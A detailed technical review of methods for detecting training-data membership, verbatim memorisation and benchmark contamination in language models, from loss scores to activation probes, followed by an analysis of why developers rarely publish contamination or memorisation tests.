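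With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this method reached an AUROC of 0.96 on WikiMIA and 0.99 on BookMIA. In both sets, members and non-members differ by date, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn that difference. When the researchers trained it on WikiMIA and tested it on arXiv papers, or the reverse, AUROC dropped to between 0.66 and 0.68. On MIMIR, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.59 for web pages and from 0.88 to 0.92 for code. But in the same comparison, average loss reached 0.78 on medical papers for Pythia, which Duan and colleagues obtained only after filtering out overlapping non-members. The MIMIR test probably used those filtered texts, so its results may also be too high.

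Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, go further and train a copy of the model to bring out what it remembers. The method has four steps:

1. Split each candidate text into an opening and a continuation.
2. Let the model write its own continuations of the opening.
3. Use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble the true one or one of several decoys from other texts.
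4. After training, generate new continuations and measure their similarity to the true one.

The decoys limit how much the reward reveals about the right answer. If the model already holds traces of the text, it should get closer to the true continuation than it would for a non-member. A refined version rewards the true continuation more often for texts that are likely members according to a score such as Min-K%.

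The refined version scored 0.78 on BookMIA, compared with 0.74 for measuring continuations without the extra training. Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on AIME competition problems from 2021 to 2024 and used those from 2025 as non-members. Their method scored 0.86, compared with 0.78 for Min-K%++, but the members and non-members again differ by date. A third test reduces the effect of this difference by pairing versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different dates. The method scored 0.61 on this test and Min-K%++ scored 0.51. Active reconstruction may well extract more than fixed scores do, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because a date difference can favour some methods over others. The method also requires training on a pool of candidate texts, which is too slow for checking a prompt before the model answers.

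Outsiders who see only a model's replies have had less success. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested DE-COP, a hidden-name test, a completion test and a new ranking method on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On short excerpts from scientific papers and Wikipedia, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. The researchers had to assume that the older texts were in the training data. Even if they were, most were probably not memorised, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on famous passages.

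### One passage or a whole dataset

A signal too weak for one passage can still support a verdict on many. Random variation partly cancels out in an average, while a consistent difference remains. If the scores are independent and follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC for averages of $n$ passages is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_n=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}_1)\right),$$

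where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.528 for one passage would become 0.76 for 100 passages and 0.99 for 1,000.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured the effect on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They cut long texts into pieces that fitted into the model's input and calculated ten scores for each, including average loss, the zlib score and several versions of Min-K%. A linear formula, fitted to 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, combined these into one score per piece. For a collection of documents, they then compared the scores with those of known non-members using

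$$t=\frac{\mu-\mu_{\text{non}}}{\sqrt{s^2+s_{\text{non}}^2}},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the collection's scores, and the subscript marks the same quantities for the known non-members. The table shows the resulting AUROC.

| Amount of text | arXiv papers | Hacker News discussions | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence (about 43 tokens) | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
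| One paragraph (as much as fits into the model's input) | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| One document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

The gains do not follow the simple formula closely, partly because passages from one source resemble each other. The Hacker News result for 500 documents was also very unstable, with a reported uncertainty of ±0.34. Still, the trend is clear for papers and encyclopaedia articles. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) used a similar method on Pythia 12B and distinguished the training and validation parts of the Pile with 1,000 texts from each source, with p-values always below 0.1.

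Pooling works only if the texts being tested closely match the texts known to be outside the training data. It magnifies any consistent difference between the two groups, so with enough texts, even a slight difference in date or style would produce a confident but false result. A publisher could run the test if it had comparable articles that certainly never reached the developer. A benchmark's owner could use questions that were set aside at random and never published. A positive result would show that the model had probably trained on the collection, but not which items it had memorised.

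A single prompt rarely contains enough text for this. A user who pastes one exam question provides perhaps a hundred tokens and no matching set of non-members. Most of the results above concern texts that appeared once or a few times in the training data, but Wei and colleagues showed that heavily repeated text is easier to detect. A detector could therefore use unusually low loss to find candidates among famous passages, though it would still need a good estimate of how predictable each passage is.

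Small changes to a memorised text can also prevent its detection. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each member with a random one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, the reference score flagged fewer than 1% of the changed texts, and average loss flagged none. Replacing 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning also hid most members. A random token is a harsher change than a typing error, but people do alter what they paste, and in a score for the whole text, one surprising word can outweigh the memorised passage around it. Scoring short spans would help with this, but it would not reveal contamination through reinforcement learning, which can leave the loss unchanged.

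## Reading memory from the model's activations

The activations used to compute a token's loss contain far more detail than the loss itself. Each layer of the model computes thousands of numbers for every token, and some of them may differ between text the model has memorised and text it predicts well without having memorised it. The model already computes these numbers to answer the prompt, so a detector that reads them adds little computation.

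### Training a probe

The simplest probe is a linear classifier. If $h$ is the list of activations for one token at one layer, the probe calculates the score

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $w$ contains a weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples until the score is close to 1 for memorised tokens and close to 0 for others. The language model itself does not change. With only two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and $b=0$, a token with activations 3 and 1 scores 0.99, and a token with activations 0 and 2 scores 0.12.

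A probe will use any difference between its two groups of examples. If all the memorised examples are speeches and all the others are product reviews, it may learn only to recognise speeches. Test sets split by date therefore give misleading results for probes as well as for methods based on loss. Researchers can limit the problem by matching each memorised example with a similar text that the model has not memorised.

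For test questions, *Excess Separability* adds the rule that activations should be read only before the answer appears. After that, they also reflect the probability the model assigns to the answer. A probe could then detect that the model does well on a question, which is the effect that contamination is supposed to explain.

### A detector for single tokens

Slonski's work on Pythia 1B, from December 2024, is the fullest attempt at a detector that marks memorised tokens in a prompt. He built it in six steps:

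1. Collect 100 texts that the model continues correctly with very high confidence, such as famous speeches, Bible passages, licences and nursery rhymes.
2. Match each with a similar text that the model has not memorised, for example another speech of the same style and length.
3. Label 10,000 tokens by hand, half of them memorised, with at most 100 from any one text.
4. Rank the model's activations by how well each separates the two groups.
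5. Use one of the best neurons to label tokens in a much larger collection of text.
6. Train probes on those labels.

He ranked the activations by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

$$d=\frac{M_1-M_2}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

If a neuron averages 5 on memorised tokens and 1 on others, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, $d$ is 2. Slonski treated values of 1 or more as a useful separation, and many neurons reached that threshold. The best one, in layer 10, classified the hand-labelled tokens with 99% accuracy on its own.

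Some neurons that separate the groups respond to certainty in general. One, at layer 13, has a correlation of about −0.7 with the probability of the model's top prediction, so using it would confuse memorised text with predictable text, much as using loss does. To avoid such neurons, Slonski added repeated passages, recalled facts and regular patterns to his examples and labelled them as not memorised. He then chose a different neuron, in layer 10, as the labeller.

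He ran the model on 200,000 documents, about 400 million tokens, from SlimPajama, a public collection of training text. He labelled a token "memorised" only if it belonged to a run of at least ten tokens all on the memorised side of the neuron's threshold, and he applied the same rule to "not memorised" tokens on the other side. This produced a million tokens of each kind. The probes reproduced these labels with 99.9% accuracy, and their accuracy was already very high at layer 3 of the model's 16 layers.

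Slonski also read 1,000 passages that his method flagged even though their average loss was above 2. In 79.2% of them, the model had memorised most of the text and a few surprising words raised the average, often because a website had put a new name into a standard template. Another 18% were disclaimers and short phrases such as "Click here to", which he considers false alarms.

To reduce the false alarms, he trained further probes to predict a graded label for the tokens the neuron had marked as memorised:

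$$\text{label}=\left(1-\frac{\min(\text{loss},2)}{2}\right)^2.$$

The label is 1 for a loss of 0, 0.25 for a loss of 1, and 0 for a loss of 2 or more. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.27 for wrongly flagged tokens and from 0.94 to 0.82 for correctly flagged ones. But a probe trained on this label partly estimates loss, so it is less independent of loss.

### How the rest of the prompt changes the score

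Slonski tested how easily other text could mislead the probe. The table shows the probe's average score, from 0 to 100, on the first 20 usable tokens of a speech.

| Speech scored | Change to the prompt | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | None | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| New | "Here is a passage from the Bible" placed before it | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| New | Five memorised speeches placed before it | 52.0 | 25.1 |
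| Memorised | None | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Memorised | "Here is a random text" placed before it | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| Memorised | Speech placed in the middle of a book | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| Memorised | Five new speeches placed before it | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Memorised | Five versions reworded with synonyms placed before it | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Memorised | Five exact copies placed before it | 37.6 | 40.8 |
| Memorised, then reworded | Five reworded versions placed before it | 0.2 | 4.2 |

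A new speech looks partly memorised when it follows memorised speeches. The effect usually disappeared after the new speech's first 20 tokens, and the model's predictions hardly changed. A detector that marks memorised tokens would therefore tend to mark slightly past the end of a memorised passage, so it would need to check whether the score persists.

Copies of a passage in the prompt can lower its memorisation score, because the model can copy the passage instead of recalling it. Slonski trained a second set of probes to detect this repetition. Their score at layer 15 was 2.5 for a memorised speech on its own, 44.6 after five reworded versions and 100 after five exact copies. As this score rose, the memorisation score fell. Loss on the original speech also rose from 0.15 to 0.92 after the reworded versions, so the model appears to copy even when this makes its predictions worse. A prompt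 that quotes the same exam question several times could therefore hide the fact that the model has memorised it. Scoring each passage separately, outside the prompt, would avoid this.

The test in the last row of the table paraphrased the speeches and also changed the text before them, so it does not show whether rewording alone made the probe fail. The model still retained some memory of the originals, since its loss was 1.26 on these speeches and 1.7 on new speeches treated in the same way.

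The probe handled interruptions better. Slonski put a full stop between every two words of a memorised speech. This badly damaged the model's predictions, but its activations still showed that the speech was memorised. Loss-based methods would be much more likely to miss it.

### How far to trust the 99.9%

The 99.9% figure measures the probe's agreement with a neuron in the same model. Each layer adds its results to the numbers that later layers take as input, so a probe placed after layer 10 can pick up the labelling neuron's contribution. The high accuracy at layer 3 is more informative, because that layer comes before the neuron. The ten-token rule also removed short and mixed passages from the test, and a detector for real prompts would probably make most of its mistakes on these.

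Slonski points out another weakness in the labelled tokens. The memorised tokens come mostly from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the others come from any kind of text, so the probes could have partly learned the difference in style. He therefore tested the probes on matched samples, where accuracy stayed near 100%. He does not say whether these samples were different from the ones he had used to find the neuron.

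The original labels came from the model's confidence, and he did not check them against Pythia's training data, although it is public. This hardly matters for the Gettysburg Address, but high confidence on a formulaic legal notice might reflect predictability rather than memorisation. The examples of repetition and regular patterns reduce this risk, but the false alarms on stock phrases suggest they do not remove it.

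Slonski found better evidence that the probes detect something involved in recall by subtracting the component of the activations that they respond to. Loss on memorised speeches rose to the level of loss on new speeches, which barely changed. Before the subtraction, the model gave "nation" a probability near 1 in Martin Luther King's "will one day live in a nation". Afterwards, its top predictions were "house" (22%) and "place" (11%), which are sensible for a model without the memory. An automatic search had tuned the strength of the subtraction to produce this pattern of losses, which makes the result less striking, but the search would probably have failed if the probes detected only style.

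Pythia 1B is also very small by current standards. Neuron numbers don't carry over from one model to another, so each developer would have to find the neurons and train the probes again. Slonski expects the approach to work on other models and says it mainly detects word-for-word memorisation.

### Probes for membership

Dai and colleagues (October 2026) trained probes on the activations at each layer to detect whether a text was in the training data. They compared the probes with a blind classifier based on word frequencies and other surface statistics. They also shuffled the labels to check that the probes then did no better than chance.

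On WikiMIA-2024-Hard, a set of Wikipedia texts split by date, the probe for Qwen2-7B clearly beat the blind classifier. Its AUROC was 0.78, much better than the 0.51 that Yin and colleagues found for Min-K%++ on the same set. But activations also encode information about people and events, which a classifier that counts words cannot use, so the probe could have beaten the blind classifier by picking up on the texts' dates rather than on memorisation.

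The other two tests used the post-training data of the open model Tulu 3 and compared texts included in that data with texts held out from it. The best results were 0.553 for Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions, and 0.605 for WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on olympiad problems. Loss then separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.61, but a membership probe did no better than before. With only a few dozen examples, a probe may have too little data to find a weak signal among thousands of activations.

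Tests with random splits have been even less encouraging. *Excess Separability* uses two versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their training data included a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, repeated 7 times for one version and 50 times for the other. A blind classifier could not distinguish these questions from the withheld ones. The paper's method looks for probe accuracy that changes across the layers in a way that surface differences cannot explain, and it found no contamination in either version. One of the four comparisons initially looked significant ($p=0.0075$), but it came from the version trained on fewer copies, and $p$ rose to 0.07 after accounting for the uncertainty of a correction. An earlier activation probe had reached only 0.54 on test questions inserted once and 0.52 on those inserted twice.

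The models may still have had some memory of the questions despite these results. Wei and colleagues detected heavily repeated questions from loss alone, although in a different model. A linear probe works only if memory of many different questions shifts the activations in a similar direction. The correction in *Excess Separability* is also noisy enough to hide a weak signal.

### Why 99.9% and 0.55 can both be right

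Slonski's probes test whether a text was memorised, while those of Dai and colleagues test whether it was in the training data. Most text in the training data is not memorised, so even a perfect detector of memorised text would miss most of it.

Suppose that a model has memorised a share $m$ of the members in a test. A perfect memory detector ranks these above every non-member, but for the other members it has nothing to detect and can only guess. Its AUROC for membership is then

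$$m\cdot 1+(1-m)\cdot\tfrac12=\frac{1+m}{2}.$$

Consider a detector that identifies memorised text perfectly but can't distinguish the other members of the training set from non-members. If the model has memorised 1% of the members, the detector's AUROC for membership is 0.505. The AUROC would be 0.55 if the model had memorised 10% of them, and 0.60 if it had memorised 20%. An AUROC of 0.55 for membership is therefore compatible with near-perfect detection of memorised text.

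It is not evidence for such detection, however, because a faint trace of every member could produce the same value. The texts used in the two papers also differ greatly. Slonski's memorised examples are famous passages that occur many times on the web, and he had already checked that the model could continue them. Dai and colleagues did not select texts in this way. Neither paper reports the obvious experiment, which is to run a token-level memory probe on known members and check whether it flags the ones that the model can recite.

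### Information held and information used

A model can hold information in its activations that does not affect its output. Dai and colleagues measure the two separately. They give the model a question followed by its reference solution and calculate the loss on each token of the solution in three ways:

- $\mathcal L_{\text{null}}$ is the loss of a baseline that knows only how often each token occurs.
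- $\mathcal L_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}$ is the loss of a linear probe that predicts the token from the activations at layer $\ell$.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{lens}}^{(\ell)}$ is the loss when the model's own final output step is applied directly to layer $\ell$.

Averaged over all tokens, the decodable information $D$ and the used information $U$ are

$$D(\ell)=\overline{\mathcal L_{\text{null}}-\mathcal L_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}},\qquad U(\ell)=\overline{\mathcal L_{\text{null}}-\mathcal L_{\text{lens}}^{(\ell)}}.$$

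If the baseline's loss is 6, the probe's is 3.5 and the output step's is 5, then $D$ is 2.5 and $U$ is 1. The remaining 1.5 is information that the layer holds but the output step cannot yet decode. "Used" here means used to predict the solution's tokens, which is narrower than in the comparison of the four properties, where it meant changing the model's answer.

To find the effect of training on members, Dai and colleagues subtract the average change for non-members:

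$$\mathrm{DiD}[X]=\overline{\Delta X}_{\text{members}}-\overline{\Delta X}_{\text{non-members}},$$

where $X$ is either $D$ or $U$. Supervised fine-tuning raised both measures more for members. The reconstruction method of Yin and colleagues, which uses reinforcement learning to bring out what a model remembers, had a different effect. It reduced $U$ for all texts but reduced it less for members, leaving a difference of about 0.2 at the final layer, while $D$ showed no comparable difference. The method seems to make existing memories easier to see in the output without adding to them.

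Dai and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, and vice versa, to find where this difference arises. On a set of olympiad problems, it arose between layers 8 and 20. Each group contained only 16 or 32 texts, so the location is approximate.

### Contamination through reinforcement learning

The experiment by Dai and colleagues with 64 training problems and 64 held-out ones also suggests why loss fails to detect contamination through reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0.05 for presenting the answer in the required format. The reward did not use the reference solution.

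The model did train on the test questions. Of the 64 included in the 640 training problems, 59 contributed to at least one update, and accuracy across all 640 rose from 54.9% in the first pass to 71.8% in the second. The model's loss on the reference solutions also rose substantially, by 0.56, but the rise was the same for members and non-members to within 0.01, because the model's general way of writing solutions had changed. After supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the loss of members had fallen by 0.16 relative to non-members.

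The information measures hardly separated the two groups either. In the deep layers, members and non-members differed by 0.002 for $D$ and 0.028 for $U$, compared with 0.042 and 0.182 after fine-tuning. Yet the gap in accuracy suggests that training on the questions affected the answers, although there was no sign that the model had memorised the solutions. A detector of memorised wording would miss this kind of contamination, perhaps correctly, since there may be no memorised wording to find, but an evaluator would still need to know about it.

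Other researchers look for traces in how the model reasons. Tao and colleagues built a benchmark by adding half of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 to a larger set for reinforcement learning. Their method, Self-Critique, relies on the idea that a model's reasoning becomes less varied on problems it was rewarded for in training. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) also looks for reasoning that has converged. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that how a model responds to a prompt is a better sign of exposure than how well it fits a fixed text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares ten detection methods and reports that reinforcement learning conceals contamination.

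*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) blanks out key information in a question and measures how far the model's activations move, and in which direction, compared with similar questions. It also measures how much the activations vary between paraphrases. If the question was memorised, the activations should change a lot when information is removed and only a little when the question is reworded. The table compares this method's AUROC with those of loss and Self-Critique on three models trained with reinforcement learning.

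| Model | Loss | Self-Critique | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| LIMR | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Each result comes from 30 members and 30 non-members, so it is uncertain by roughly 0.1 to 0.15 in either direction. The members were olympiad problems from each model's training data, and the non-members came from the 2026 AIME. Loss separated the two groups fairly well in two models, although Dai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left almost no difference in loss. The older problems may have appeared in pre-training, or they may differ in style. In either case, the table is weak evidence that activations reveal contamination from reinforcement learning.

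### How recall starts and continues

A detector would be more trustworthy if researchers knew which parts of the model produce recall. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits, small sets of connections between a model's components that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. They used GPT-Neo 125M and 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it could recite perfectly. They located the point where recall begins by shortening each passage's opening until the model stopped reciting.

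They then paired similar prompts that led to different continuations, swapped activations between them, and identified the connections that mattered most. A circuit for starting recall needed 141 connections, 0.43% of the model's total, while one for continuing a recitation needed only 14. Disrupting the starting circuit also stopped recitations already under way, cutting the share of correct next tokens from 97% to 12%. The continuing circuits had much less effect on whether recall started.

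Blocking recall also worked on other kinds of text. On web pages, disrupting the starting circuit reduced correct recall from 90.5% to 5.2%. Causing recall was harder. The best attempt on web pages raised it only from 5.2% to 23.8%. Lasy and colleagues suggest that different kinds of text may trigger recall in different ways. The circuits also worked poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt, so the exact connections depend partly on the chosen pairs.

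The study examined text generated by the model. But a model also predicts the next token at every position in a prompt, so the same circuits may be active while it processes a memorised passage. If so, a probe trained on tokens from the middle of recitations could miss the first few tokens of a passage, where recall is only starting.

### Memory built on general computation

Models may not store memorised content in a separate place that a probe could read. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on four-digit additions, 5% of which had random wrong answers that the models could learn only by memorising them. The models first learned to add, and at that stage they gave the correct sum even for the mislabelled examples. They memorised the wrong answers later.

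The model still did the addition, then replaced the result with the memorised answer. Du and colleagues applied the final output step to earlier layers and checked the first digit of the answer. At the second-to-last layer, this digit matched the correct sum in about 50% of the memorised examples and the memorised answer in about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

Memorisation changed individual neurons only slightly. One neuron was active for sums in certain ranges both before and after. For the memorised false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the neuron's activation dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped suppress the correct answer, 7564. When the researchers restored the earlier activations, the model lost many of its memorised answers but could still add.

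In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers to memorise. Removing the mentor's identity from the activations harmed recall of the wrong answers, so memorisation had built on the reasoning steps, even though a model could in principle have stored those answers without working out who the mentor was.

These models had only four or eight layers and no other training, so large models may behave differently. If they behave similarly, a probe has to detect small deviations in neurons that mainly serve other functions, unless developers train models to store memorised content in chosen neurons. The results also suggest that when a model gives the old answer to an altered puzzle, the correct answer may still be readable in an earlier layer. A mismatch between the two answers could be a sign that the model is using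 memorised content, but no one has shown that this works for ordinary prompts.

### When measures of memory disagree

Every probe needs labelled examples, and the labels depend on how the researcher measures memory. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) compared three such measures, which they also call probes although none reads activations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on canaries, unique strings that make memory easy to check. Each canary contained a secret of 16 random characters. They then trained the model further on unrelated data and measured whether its memory of the canaries had changed.

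One measure was the average change in loss over the first 20 tokens of the expected reply, which included an introductory phrase and most of the secret. The second was the change in loss on the whole secret, and the third was the share of strings that the model reproduced exactly. The table shows three cases in which the measures gave conflicting results.

| Case | First 20 tokens | Whole secret | Exact recall |
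|---|---|---|---|
| Damage near the end of the secret | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | Fell from 100% to 88% |
| Change in the introductory phrase | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | Stayed at 100% |
| Secrets that the model had only partly learned | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | Stayed at 0% |

In the first case, the damage affected the last token of the secret, which lay outside the 20-token window. In the second, about 99% of the change was in the introductory phrase, so the measure falsely suggested memory loss. In the third, loss decreased on the early part of the secret but increased on the secret as a whole, which could mean that the model had become better at the format but not at the secret.

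Fan and colleagues selected these cases after seeing the results, and two smaller models did not reproduce all of them. The changes in loss are also tiny. But the causes apply beyond these cases, because any measure over a fixed window can miss part of a memory or include unrelated text. Even exact recall depended on the number of attempts. In the first case, the model produced the secret in 53 of 60 trials with one attempt and in 58 with sixteen. A probe trained on labels from one attempt would learn to classify the other five trials as forgotten.

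## Why developers seldom test for memorisation

Developers have everything a detector could use: the training data, the token probabilities and the activations. Few of them publish anything they learn from these about memorised content. What they do publish is fairly well documented, but their reasons for publishing so little mostly have to be inferred.

### What developers publish

The widest survey covers train-test overlap. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the shared procedure for measuring overlap, examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. A developer could score 1 in either of two ways, and all others scored 0. It could make its training data public, which would let anyone measure the overlap, or it could publish overlap figures for public benchmarks on which it reported results and describe its method clearly. Zhang and colleagues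 did not judge the quality of the method.

Nine developers scored 1. EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and BigCode had released their training data, while OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple had published an analysis. Of the other 21, Google gave too little detail about its method and 20 had published no analysis. The researchers wrote to every developer that initially scored 0, and Writer, Alibaba and Apple supplied new information only after this request.

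A developer could score 1 even if its overlap figures were incomplete. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on eight public test sets but gave their overlap with its training data for only six. Alibaba gave overlap figures for eight of its fourteen test sets. The company Writer searched its training data for 27 test sets and found some overlap with 13.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a stricter and more recent count, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its flagship model. Twelve published results on capability tests, but none adequately disclosed the overlap between those tests and its training data.

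The drop from nine developers to none is partly due to the index's rules. A company earned the point only if it reported overlap for every capability test on which it published results, so some analyses that passed the earlier survey would have failed. The index also leaves out non-profit developers such as AI2. But OpenAI did change its practice. It published an analysis for GPT-4, whereas Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's record for the model o3, lists overlap as "Not disclosed".

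The average overall score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that the criteria changed between the two editions. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones, so the size of the fall means little. The drop in participation is a clearer sign of declining openness. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% in 2025.

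### Testing without publishing

These counts measure disclosure, so they miss any tests that developers run but do not publish. Google, for example, states in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that it removed test questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data by matching n-grams, comparing meaning and using a model to find further matches. It received no point because it gave no figure for the overlap. Google also reports results on HiddenMath, an internal test that it has never published, to avoid relying entirely on this filtering.

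All of these are checks for presence. A few developers do test what a model can recall, which is a separate matter. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a policy think tank brief, cites such tests in the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. For Gemma 3, Google gave the model 50 tokens of a training text and compared its next 50 with the original. A continuation counted as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if it differed by no more than 10%.

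Tests like these measure the rate of memorisation in a sample of training text. They do not identify which test questions or books the model can recall, which is what an evaluator or an author would want to know. OpenAI and Anthropic published contamination audits in 2026, but developers still do not routinely report contamination for every model and test.

### Different people write the tests and train the models

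Before models were trained on web-scale data, whoever designed a test usually supplied both the training set and the test set, and could keep them apart. Zhang and colleagues explain that this arrangement no longer holds because developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private, while researchers elsewhere write the tests and often publish them. Test questions can enter the training data through copies on the web, through the documents they were based on, or through a commercial model service that stored them when someone submitted them.

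This change is well documented and explains why test authors cannot check for overlap. Developers can still download a public test and search their own data, so the change does not explain why they don't. A large company may lack a complete record of its training data. Training has several stages with different datasets, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers do not always document these well internally. A search of only the pre-training data would miss a test question that entered during fine-tuning.

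### No agreed definition and no reliable detector

Developers have no common measure of overlap, as the methods that Zhang and colleagues collected from published reports show.

| Model | Minimum match | What the developer counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 to 13 tokens | Whether a question had any match |
| PaLM | 8 tokens | Share of the question's n-grams that matched |
| Llama 2 | More than 10 tokens | Share of the question's tokens inside a match |
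| GPT-4 | 50 characters | Whether any of three random excerpts matched |

The choice in the last column can matter as much as the length of the match. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 12-word sentence, which contains ten runs of three words. If three of those runs occur in the training data and together cover seven of the words, the score is 1 when any match counts, 0.30 as a share of runs and 0.58 as a share of words. A developer could therefore describe the same question as contaminated or as mostly clean.

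For Llama 3.1, Meta chose the threshold for each test that showed the most significant difference between the model's results on all questions and on the clean ones. This makes an effect on the score easier to find, but it also makes the overlap figures hard to compare across tests.

Memorisation has even more definitions than overlap. Stout adds that engineers, privacy researchers and lawyers use the word differently, so a developer that reported "2% memorised" could expect each group to interpret the figure differently.

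The lack of a definition is documented, but it is a weak reason for not testing. Five developers published an analysis although no standard method exists, and Zhang and colleagues ask only that other developers do the same, using any method they prefer. They compare this request to the rule that statisticians publish confidence intervals. They also offered developers a shared procedure with ready-made software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

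Detectors are also known to be unreliable. Most methods based on token probabilities barely beat guessing on texts that a model saw once, and probes have not yet been shown to work well on large models. This may discourage developers from testing, but that is an inference. Unreliability would be a good reason not to put warnings on users' prompts, but it doesn't justify failing to check a benchmark, because a developer can search its data for the questions and then test whether the model completes them. Unreliable detectors are a much bigger problem for outsiders. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer could defeat some outside tests by training its model not to reveal what it has memorised.

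### The cost of searching

Training sets often run to several terabytes, and Zhang and colleagues say that comparing them with test questions is the computationally demanding step in their procedure. Even so, they say n-gram matching takes little computation. Their program loads the n-grams of all the test questions into memory, then reads through the training data once and marks each n-gram it finds. A machine that reads one gigabyte a second would get through ten terabytes in under three hours. Matching takes longer than reading, but a developer can split the data among many machines.

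Wan and colleagues quote IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. A single search for test questions would probably add little to such a budget. Agreeing on a method, running it and getting the results approved may be a greater obstacle than the expense. One company declined to take part in the 2025 index because its team was too busy to prepare a report.

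Cost is a stronger reason not to build a detector for ordinary prompts than not to test benchmarks. A developer cannot list future prompts in advance, so it would need to keep a permanent index of the training data on many terabytes of fast disks, as OLMoTrace does. It would still have to test whether the model had memorised the text that the search found. The size of the training data is documented, but the claim that cost has deterred developers from testing benchmarks is an inference, and not a very convincing one.

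### Lower scores

A test for overlap usually threatens a developer's published results. Suppose that a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the developer finds 200 of them in its training data. If the model got 95% of those right, its accuracy on the other 800 is

$$\frac{0.80\cdot 1000-0.95\cdot 200}{800}=76.25\%.$$

A competitor that scored 79% and never checked for memorisation would now appear to have the better model, so each developer has a reason to wait until the others publish.

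Wan and colleagues observe that companies use evaluation results to market their models as more capable than those of competitors, and that investors and the press rely on the same results. Developers may therefore avoid testing for memorisation to protect their scores, but this is an inference, because no developer has said so.

A test can also raise a score, because accuracy on the remaining questions will be higher if the overlapping ones happen to be the hardest. A developer that finds little overlap could also use the result to answer critics. After OpenAI reported o3's results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, some people accused the company of cheating. OpenAI denied it, and Zhang and colleagues use the case to argue that such accusations are hard to settle without published figures.

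A developer that doesn't publish also leaves others to discover the memorisation. Zhang and colleagues recall that OpenAI reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on programming problems from the website Codeforces. An outsider then found that the model solved all ten pre-2021 problems he tried and none of the recent ones. A gap that wide is hard to explain without some form of memory, even if the older problems were easier. Zhang and colleagues also cite the research organisation Transluce, which found that Claude 3.5 answered broken hacking exercises from memory. This is unusually clear evidence, because a model cannot work out the answer to a broken exercise.

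Secrecy or fear of revealing the data can hardly explain why IBM did not earn the point for overlap. It scored 95 out of 100, the highest result in the index's history, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it. Perhaps nobody with influence over the company had asked for the overlap figures. Three developers supplied information when Zhang and colleagues wrote to them, which also suggests that a lack of requests may be part of the reason.

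### Evidence for a court

A developer that tests which books its model can recite creates a record that publishers could demand in a lawsuit, since each side in an American civil case can generally obtain relevant internal records from the other. Wan and colleagues report that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about training data, and mention that Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. That case concerned pirated copies of books, not what the model had memorised, so it bears more directly on records of which books were in the training data. The risk of lawsuits plausibly discourages memorisation tests too, but this is an inference.

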